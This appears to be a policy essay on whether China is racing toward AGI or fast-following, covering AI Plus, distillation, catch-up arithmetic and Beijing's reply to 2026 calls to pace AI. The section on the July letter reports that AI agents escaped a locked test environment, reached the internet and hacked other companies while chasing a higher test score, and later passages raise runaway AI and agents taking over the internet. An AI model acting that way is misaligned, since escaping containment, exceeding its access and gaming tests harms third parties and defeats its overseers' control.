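The chip shortage limits how soon China could take the lead in frontier AI, but it does not show whether China wants the lead. Some analysts see China as a racer that aims to reach the most powerful AI first. Other analysts see it as a fast follower that lets others make the advances, then copies them, makes them cheaper and spreads them. China's main AI policy, AI Plus, fits the fast-follower description better, though the largest Chinese AI companies talk more like racers.

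### What AI Plus asks for

Beijing announced AI Plus in 2024, modelling it on the Internet Plus campaign of 2015. The plan had little content at first. In July 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials across the country raise resources for AI projects.

A month later, the State Council, China's cabinet, supplied the details in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It proposes using AI in crop breeding, farm machinery, tutoring, diagnosis, care for the elderly and early warning of threats to public security. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90%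 by 2030. It wants China to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

These targets are less demanding than they sound. The State Council's 90% target for 2030 is for devices and agents, although The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes it as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. The council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones, home appliances and wearables, so China could make a good deal of progress as people replace their old phones. The State Council did not specify how officials should measure the rate.

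The AI Plus plan also set no budget. It called for more government funding, "patient capital" and public procurement, and put the state planning agency in charge of coordination. Much of the money has to come from local governments, state-owned companies and investors. Even before the State Council published the details, Liaoning province had responded to the slogan with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

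Ministries have since written plans for single sectors. A plan for manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, with specialised models for every industry. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026) describes the industry ministry's plan for software, which aims to spread AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028.

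The AI Plus text does not mention AGI. The State Council asked for research into new model architectures, more efficient training and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would be as useful to a company pursuing AGI as to one serving factories. But it set no target for how capable Chinese models should become.

### From first mover to wide adoption

China's previous national plan, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), was more openly competitive. It aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. Americans who believe China is racing often start their argument from this document.

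| | 2017 plan | AI Plus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | AI driving growth throughout the economy |
| Main number for 2030 | A core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan | Over 90% adoption of new smart devices and agents |
| Defence and security | Civilian and military researchers share results and resources | AI helps in "maintaining and shaping national security" |
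| AGI | No mention | No mention |

The change is real, but the 2017 plan is poor evidence of a race to AGI. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as facial recognition and industrial automation, in which they wanted to lead the world. Those leaders had not yet seen what large language models could do.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AGI. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), it was the first consequential national policy document to do so. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft, after listing other technologies to encourage, called on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". A forum post,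 *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that this takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it can be read as "general-purpose AI". Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many of the world's best models. A government planning to race to AGI would probably have given it more than a clause, unless it wanted to keep those plans secret.

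### The case that Beijing is not racing

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution specialist on Chinese technology, stated this view most clearly in testimony to a House committee in April. He said Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen a wide range of industries and services. In his account, China is competing instead to make models efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines.

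Chan's evidence comes partly from the text of the national plans and partly from where the money goes. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

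The spending gap is harder to interpret than the plans, since China may spend less on frontier models only because it has less to spend. Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to a lack of chips and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. If shortage is the main reason, China could start racing once it had enough chips, but the low orders for H200s suggest that shortage is not the whole explanation.

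The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the Five-Year Plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) describes officials who want widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. But Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* argues that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and is betting heavily on it. Putting applications ahead of AGI is therefore compatible with making AI a high priority.

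#### Who told the story of a race

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the passage. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

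That evidence mostly shows who warned about China and what they wanted at the time. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Scale AI and Palantir warned Washington about China while winning large defence contracts. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every policy it requested. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim one official later decided was a sales pitch.

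This record is a good reason to distrust companies' claims about China, but it doesn't show whether China is racing, since Altman could have been wrong in 2017 and right by 2026. The Transformer article also offers evidence about China itself. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, and leading scientists such as Andrew Yao believe that true AGI will need a body, which makes them less inclined to rely entirely on bigger language models. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

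The lack of chip pooling is weaker evidence than it seems, because American companies reached the frontier without their government pooling chips, and Chinese companies could try to do the same. The lack of pooling does count against a secret state project on the scale that Altman described.

Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat America to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if belief in a race spreads.

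#### Carnegie's policy cycles

Singer and Sheehan, both at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that Chinese leaders loosen AI rules and encourage growth when they think China is behind, and reassert control when they feel confident. Singer and Sheehan support this with regulatory, investment and economic data from four periods.

| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
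| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America or ahead in key areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations and rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, then record youth unemployment | Softer rules for AI |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Rapid adoption with some tighter controls |

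China's rules for chatbots fit this pattern. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected publicly, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. China had also just seen how far ahead OpenAI was, and the final version three months later was much milder.

The history covers only four periods, and until 2025 technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so it cannot show which mattered more. It does suggest that Beijing adjusts its rules to its own position, not to how careful other countries are. An American pause might make China more confident as its companies caught up, and if the pattern held, its leaders would then tighten control. But their past controls covered content, company power and data, and did not require developers to train weaker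 models.

### The case that China wants to lead

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build more than applications. The founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said their goal is AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu has gone further, with a roadmap to superintelligence. Chan and the Transformer article both acknowledge these aims. The companies' budgets are small next to American ones, but their models have stayed within months of the frontier, so the small budgets don't prove that the stated goals are insincere.

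The state is also spending heavily on chips, where it thinks China is weakest. Chan doubts that Beijing is pursuing AGI but describes its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like". The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through foreign controls, especially in semiconductors. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, and the government supports companies developing the machines needed to make these chips. AI Plus adds national coordination of data centres, electricity and computing clusters.

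A fast follower would need many of the same things as a racer, since putting AI into every factory also takes chips and data centres. But a network built to run hospital assistants could also help train a frontier model, so China's spending on adoption shortens the time it would need to become a racer.

Beijing has also begun to guard its leading developers. According to reports cited by Singer and Sheehan, provincial officials screen prospective investors in DeepSeek, and some of the company's staff have handed in their passports. The authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These controls are much weaker than the secrecy around nuclear weapons, but stronger than a government would normally impose on a maker of office software.

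China's military plans support the same conclusion. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' shift to "intelligentised" warfare, which uses more AI and autonomous systems. Chinese strategists hope this will let their forces catch up with and eventually overtake the American military. Most of this does not require AGI, but the armed forces have an obvious reason to want better models than their rival's.

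R. David Edelman, a former White House official who teaches at MIT, thinks both countries use talk of a race for their own purposes. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he describes the race as "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it is a political and economic imperative. Chan, on the same podcast, calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Both think Chinese officials are now pursuing wide use of AI, and Edelman thinks competition is part of the reason.

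#### Anthropic's two scenarios

The most detailed recent argument from this side is Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, America has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, and its lead has grown to between 12 and 24 months. In the other, America has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state uses them at home and abroad for surveillance, hacking and war.

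Anthropic argues that the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. Its evidence includes tens of billions of dollars of state investment in AI and chips, the Party's use of AI for censorship and repression, and the military's purchases of commercial systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that an army could put a new capability into use within weeks.

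Most of this evidence shows that the Party would use powerful AI dangerously, and less of it shows that the Party is trying to reach AGI first. The argument does not depend on China racing. Anthropic accepts that AI Plus is about adoption, but fears that China could gain an advantage by using slightly weaker models faster and more widely. If so, a fast follower could threaten the United States nearly as much as a racer, and a long American pause would look risky even to someone who accepts Chan's account of Chinese aims.

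Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells access to frontier models, competes with cheaper Chinese ones, and asks in the paper for tighter chip controls, action against copying and more exports of American AI. All three would help its business. Its warnings still deserve an answer on their merits, particularly where it cites court cases, government tests and statements by Chinese executives.

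Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replies to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that armies and economies have always taken decades to absorb general-purpose technologies such as electricity. He also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than America, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, a lead of a few months matters much less than Anthropic thinks.

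A reader replied that Ding hardly considers that AI could improve very quickly by helping to build its successors. The gap is serious because even China's own standards committee now sees signs that this is happening. Ding and Anthropic therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will change the world, and only partly about China. Fast progress also makes Beijing's older plans a less reliable guide. The State Council published AI Plus eight months before the release of Mythos, after which a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to people "still sharpening our swords" while the other side has a machine gun.

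### Do company aims or state aims decide?

Alibaba and DeepSeek want AGI, and the government mainly wants AI used throughout the economy. Much of the evidence on both sides is consistent given this difference. Whether the companies or the government matter more depends on what the United States does.

If America paused alone and Beijing made no decision in response, whether Chinese companies kept advancing the frontier would depend on their own aims. DeepSeek does not need an order from the State Council to train a stronger model, and AI Plus would give it customers, public contracts and a reason to continue. A government indifferent to AGI would not necessarily stop its companies from pursuing it. In America, the companies that developed frontier AI were far more ambitious about it than their government was.

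If the two governments agreed on a limit, the Chinese state's aims would matter more than its companies' aims, because Beijing can overrule its companies when it cares enough. In its crackdown on technology firms after 2020, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group days before trading, and destroyed most of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. If an agreement restricted AGI research but not the use of AI in factories, hospitals and robots, the government would give up less of what it says it wants. That makes a mutual agreement somewhat more plausible than it would be if the state shared Alibaba's ambitions.

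USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that China's leaders have pushed AI companies to use domestic chips but have so far not put similar pressure on them over how they train their models. The training method at issue was distillation, one of the main ways Chinese companies follow American ones.

### How a follower keeps up

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves a follower time and money. A company that wants its model to repair software could pay engineers to write thousands of worked repairs, or it could have an American model produce them in a few days. American developers forbid this and try to block it, and Anthropic says that Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around those restrictions. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

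A follower benefits from a leader in other ways. It can read the leader's papers, hire people who know its methods, and use its models as research assistants. If an American company shows that a new kind of training works, a Chinese company can also copy the idea without spending months on the approaches that failed.

This means that an American pause would also take something away from China. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose China is L months behind and normally advances as fast as America. If a share d of its progress depends on new American output, and that help ends when America pauses, China continues at a speed of 1 − d. It then draws level after

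L / (1 − d) months.

The table uses a lead of eight months. All its figures are illustrative, including the lead.

| Share of progress that depends on the leader (d) | Months to draw level | Months needed afterwards for each further month of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 10 |

China would catch up in eight months if none of its progress depended on American work, in 16 months if half did, and in more than six years if 90% did. In that last case, a unilateral pause would look fairly safe.

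The formula is too optimistic for America, however, because China would not lose American help on the first day. Published papers would remain available, and American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models. Until China drew level, it would only be repeating work American developers had already done, and it could keep distilling their best models to do so. With full access to that work, it might need only about eight months to catch up, whatever the value of d. The longer times would apply only if American companies also cut off Chinese access, and they cannot withdraw ideas that are already public.

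In Gan's model of an AI agreement, a follower six months behind, with d starting at 81%, catches up in 12 months. This is between the six months it would take with full continued access and the almost 32 months the simple formula would give.

#### How large is d?

Nobody has measured how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, but Anthropic suggests that they depend on it heavily. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which these laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own sources of data. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is independent evidence, since it was partly due to better American defences against distillation.

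Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Chinese companies have also made their own advances. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing power and memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot developed a different technique for the same problem. Companies that could only copy would not have had these methods to publish. Chan's evidence suggests that d is well below 1 but does not give a figure.

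The speed at which China has closed past gaps does little to show whether it is a fast follower. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the rapid narrowing of the performance gap to argue that no country can hold a lead in AI for long. But the gap would narrow quickly whether Chinese companies were very good at copying or very good at research. If the West paused, only the copiers would slow down.

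The share probably differs between companies and will change over time. A start-up with few chips has more to gain from copying than Alibaba. Chinese models are also becoming good enough to help with research, which would reduce the need for American ones. On the other hand, the formula holds China's research speed at its present level, and the new limits on rented chips may reduce it. An estimate of d from 2025 could therefore be badly wrong by the time anyone paused.

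### Would a follower stop at the frontier?

A follower that caught up with the leader would have no stronger model to distil and would have to pay for its own failed experiments. At d = 0.5, each further month of progress would take it two months. If Beijing mainly wants cheap, useful AI for its factories and hospitals, it might decide that the existing frontier is good enough and use its scarce chips to run models instead of training bigger ones.

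Past experience suggests that China would not stop once it reached the frontier. Edelman recalls that China followed in earlier generations of wireless technology, then used standards, manufacturing and investment to get ahead in 5G, until American security officials despaired of their country's dependence on foreign equipment. In facial recognition, Chinese companies caught up and then came to dominate the world market. These are only rough precedents, because leading in AI is more expensive than leading in facial recognition, and neither case involved a rival that had paused.

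A pause would also change what China could hope to gain. Its leaders may show little interest in reaching AGI first because they do not expect to beat Western companies that spend many times as much. If those companies paused for a year, China would for the first time have a realistic chance of getting there first. Alibaba and DeepSeek would ask for more chips and money, and the army might support them. Officials who had been content with applications would have to decide whether to refuse, and AI Plus would not prevent them from agreeing.

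Evidence that China is a fast follower therefore gives only limited support to a unilateral pause. It suggests that an immediate Chinese sprint is less likely and that China might slow down for a while. But a company that releases weaker models because it has less to copy is no more reciprocating than one that has run out of chips, and it would speed up again as soon as it found another source of ideas. Chinese leaders could also let their companies catch up with the paused American companies and then decide to race, without ever considering whether to match the American restraint.

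## The 2026 calls to slow AI and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and said that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Two days later a Chinese government spokesperson condemned "fear-mongering". This is the closest thing on record to a direct test of whether China would reciprocate, but the reply is hard to count as a refusal because no government had made China an offer. Donald Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown before Beijing replied, and in his essay Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China.

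### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

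A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could sign it without agreeing on when a slowdown would be necessary.

On the first day, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models signed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI also backed the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expects that AI development may one day accelerate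 so much that the world will need to pace it.

The letter gave China little to respond to. It envisaged international pacing of AI development, but it asked for help from the US government, which had not agreed.

People in the industry grew more worried over the next six weeks. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, writes that the public argument of the following days began with that resignation.

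### Amodei's essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

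His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

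Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model and that outsiders confirm that they have. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study.

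ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also his warning that America and everyone else would be in grave danger if China took the lead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures, done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

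For an American who worries about China, slowing down and keeping the chip controls go together. A company can safely slow down only if no rival is about to overtake it, and the controls hold back its closest foreign rivals. The arrangement looks like a bad deal to Beijing because the controls would stay whether or not China agreed to slow down. The United States would slow down too, but it would be further ahead.

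Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, thinks that if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, the obvious question for Beijing is "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said they agreed with Amodei, but none of the three could commit the United States to anything.

Several Western critics were as suspicious as the Chinese ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it,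 and asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

### What Chinese officials and newspapers said

The essay appeared in the middle of another quarrel about AI, and the order of events affects how much Beijing's words reveal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Three US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale |
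| 9 September | China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 13 September | Trump plays down the calls for a slowdown, and the Global Times attacks the essay |
| 14 September | China's foreign ministry responds, and TC260 publishes its third AI safety framework |
| 20 September | American and Chinese officials hold their first AI talks under the trade mechanism |

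#### The foreign ministry

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered a question about the slowdown calls at a routine briefing. According to the official English account, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve no one's interest and said that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI.

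The Chinese wording is less clearly a dismissal of the danger than the English "fear-mongering", which suggests that fears about AI are exaggerated. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo objects to 散播各种威胁叙事, which means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". These could be narratives about a threat from AI or from China, and Amodei's essay contains both. Xinhua's Chinese headline is closer to the English because it shortens the phrase to "AI threat narratives", but a headline is an editor's summary.

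The accounts also differ about what the reporter asked. In the Chinese version, the reporter asked about remarks by Altman and Musk on slowing AI down and did not mention Amodei or chips. ABC News says the question was about Amodei's essay. If the Chinese version is complete, Guo was answering a question about a slowdown, not about containment, which makes the answer slightly more discouraging. But Guo did not say, in either language, that China would refuse to slow down or under what conditions it might agree to.

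#### The commerce ministry

Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. This appears to be a mistake. The ministry used almost the same words on 9 September in its reply to the accusation about distillation (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). That was three days before Amodei published the essay, so the statement cannot be evidence of what Beijing thought about it.

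It does show how Beijing talks to another government about AI. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese companies, but also offered constructive talks on equal terms. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese text, the ministry says that the large-model industry is at a stage when risks keep emerging, and that it hopes the two countries can manage them through dialogue. Xinhua's English report leaves out both remarks. Guo's reply to the company heads contained no threat or offer.

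#### The state press

The Global Times, a combative state-run newspaper, was much more explicit than the foreign ministry. Its editorial said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC News quotes the newspaper's complaint that the essay was "packed with containment provisions".

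A commentary carried by Beijing Daily on 13 September said the essay seemed to promote *fan neijuan*, or "anti-involution", in the AI industry but had exposed the true aims of some people in American technology. Beijing uses this phrase for its own campaign to stop Chinese companies from ruining one another through excessive competition, so the idea of restraining a destructive race is familiar in China. The commentary, whose headline blamed America's "tech right", attacked the people who proposed it and their motives.

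Newspapers like these have some freedom to be harsher than the government, so their editorials indicate what officials will tolerate rather than state policy. Amodei was also easy to criticize because he had written openly that he wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead.

### Chinese experts and engineers

The Global Times interviewed three Chinese experts for a report that People's Daily republished. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while seeking to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. In May she had proposed that the two governments cooperate on testing and on communicating about incidents, so her hostility to Amodei's proposal did not come from opposition to AI safety.

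Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, made the most detailed criticism of the motives behind the essay. He argued that a company looks more like strategic infrastructure than an ordinary business once it persuades people that its technology will decide the future of nations, and that this raises its value and makes it harder for rivals to enter the market. But Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

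Other Chinese specialists had taken the subject seriously before the essay appeared. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, asked in May for red lines on the use of AI in nuclear command. A centre at Fudan University described in neutral terms an earlier Anthropic argument for a pause, including the worry that AI able to develop its own successors could improve faster than governments could respond.

In the safety framework it published on the day of Guo's briefing, the national standards committee, TC260, also warns that AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement, which is the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. This official guidance is hard to reconcile with Guo's complaint about threat narratives if Guo meant that the danger was imaginary, but the two are compatible if Guo was objecting to how Americans talk about it. The minister of state security had also recently called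 for faster work on managing AI risks.

The engineers who would have to slow down had their own reasons for distrust. On 13 September Shengyu Liu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI calculations efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within six months or a year. He keeps going because, he writes, if he held up DeepSeek's training, other companies' models "would develop all the same" and end his career anyway.

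Liu reasons like a player in the games described at the start who is sure that everyone else will race. That reasoning doesn't settle what he would do if everyone else stopped. He would stop too if he were playing an assurance game, and he clearly does not enjoy what he calls a "cruel arms race". But he also wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. A slowdown that left those two companies ahead would lead to the future he most dislikes. Liu wrote after the release of a DeepSeek model and speaks only for himself, though the popularity of his post suggests that many Chinese readers share some of his feelings.

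### What did Beijing refuse?

The United States made no offer in September that China could have accepted. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September Trump complained of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Guo spoke in Beijing the following afternoon. Later on 14 September Trump denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI and said that the United States had to keep its lead over China (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). In his view, all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

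If the two governments are in a trust dilemma, each should restrain itself only when it thinks the other probably will too. A Chinese official who read Trump's remarks would have put the chance of American restraint near zero, so even a Chinese government that badly wanted a mutual slowdown had no reason to volunteer for one that week.

At least three explanations fit the hostile reply. China may reject any slowdown, it may reject only one on Amodei's terms, or it may have replied that way because it was answering a company that had no power to make a deal.

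| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China rejects any slowdown | Officials object to slowing down even when nobody mentions chips, and keep the subject out of negotiations | No Chinese official has offered to slow down, and neither government has announced talks about speed | TC260 shares some of the fears behind the proposal |
| China rejects these terms | Critics attack the chip limits and the American lead, while officials discuss safety elsewhere | The Global Times and its experts concentrated on containment, and talks began on 20 September | Guo mentioned neither chips nor the American lead |
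| China was answering a company | A brief reply from a junior level, with Washington's own proposals handled separately | A spokesperson gave two sentences, and the official dialogue went ahead | State newspapers treated the essay as part of an American strategy |

The reply itself does little to separate them. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China rejects any slowdown, and expects such a China to respond with hostility 95% of the time. A China with some other view, faced with the same essay, would do so 90% of the time. After the hostile reply the probability is

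(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92,

or about 41%. Now add the talks and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on later that month. If a China opposed to any slowdown would have joined them with probability 0.8, and another China with probability 0.95, the figure falls to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but reasonable alternatives give a similar result, because the reply was predictable and the talks were cheap.

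The explanation based on terms has the most support in what Chinese critics wrote. Nearly all of them attacked the chip restrictions, the wish to widen the American lead or Anthropic's commercial motives. Later events are also consistent with it. In November, Beijing objected to an American-led declaration on AI but still went ahead with the Shenzhen summit.

However, none of those critics said they would support a slowdown if Washington dropped the controls. A government that doesn't want a deal can use unacceptable terms as a reason to refuse, without explaining its real position. Chinese officials have also had several chances since September to propose a slowdown on their own terms, but they have announced no such proposal.

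Amodei spoke for a company and had no authority to lift a chip ban or bind OpenAI, but that alone cannot explain the tone of Beijing's answer, because Beijing had been just as angry at three US government agencies a few days earlier. However, the commerce ministry offered talks to the government while Guo offered nothing to the companies, as one would expect if Beijing reserves bargaining for states.

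To tell these explanations apart, Washington would have to make its own offer, one that bound American and Chinese companies equally and did not depend on new limits on Chinese chips. If China objected only to Amodei's terms, it would at least ask for details of that offer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeats the combination that Beijing disliked, asking the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anyone in Beijing who had read the September essay as a plan to stay ahead would see the sequel as confirming that reading.

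### Forecasts before the September summit

Most analysts expected Trump and Xi to agree on little or nothing about the speed of AI. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, with Trump opposed to a slowdown and Congress divided. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised, in the rest of its title, against counting them out. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely too but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

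The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted more from the meeting. It urged the two governments to share their worries about loss of control and begin explicitly discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. It thought recent incidents with runaway AI had created an opening that the governments would be foolish not to test.

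Some of the reasons for pessimism predated the essay. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century left officials wary of any deal that might slow the country down or keep it in second place. Some people in China also suspect that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain China's technical secrets.

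That suspicion would make Amodei's verification method hard to extend to China. If the global step relied on the same kind of evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access would have to work inside DeepSeek or Alibaba, where they would see much more than an inspector counting chips would. China did accept monitoring stations under the nuclear test-ban treaty, but those stations detect explosions without revealing weapon designs.

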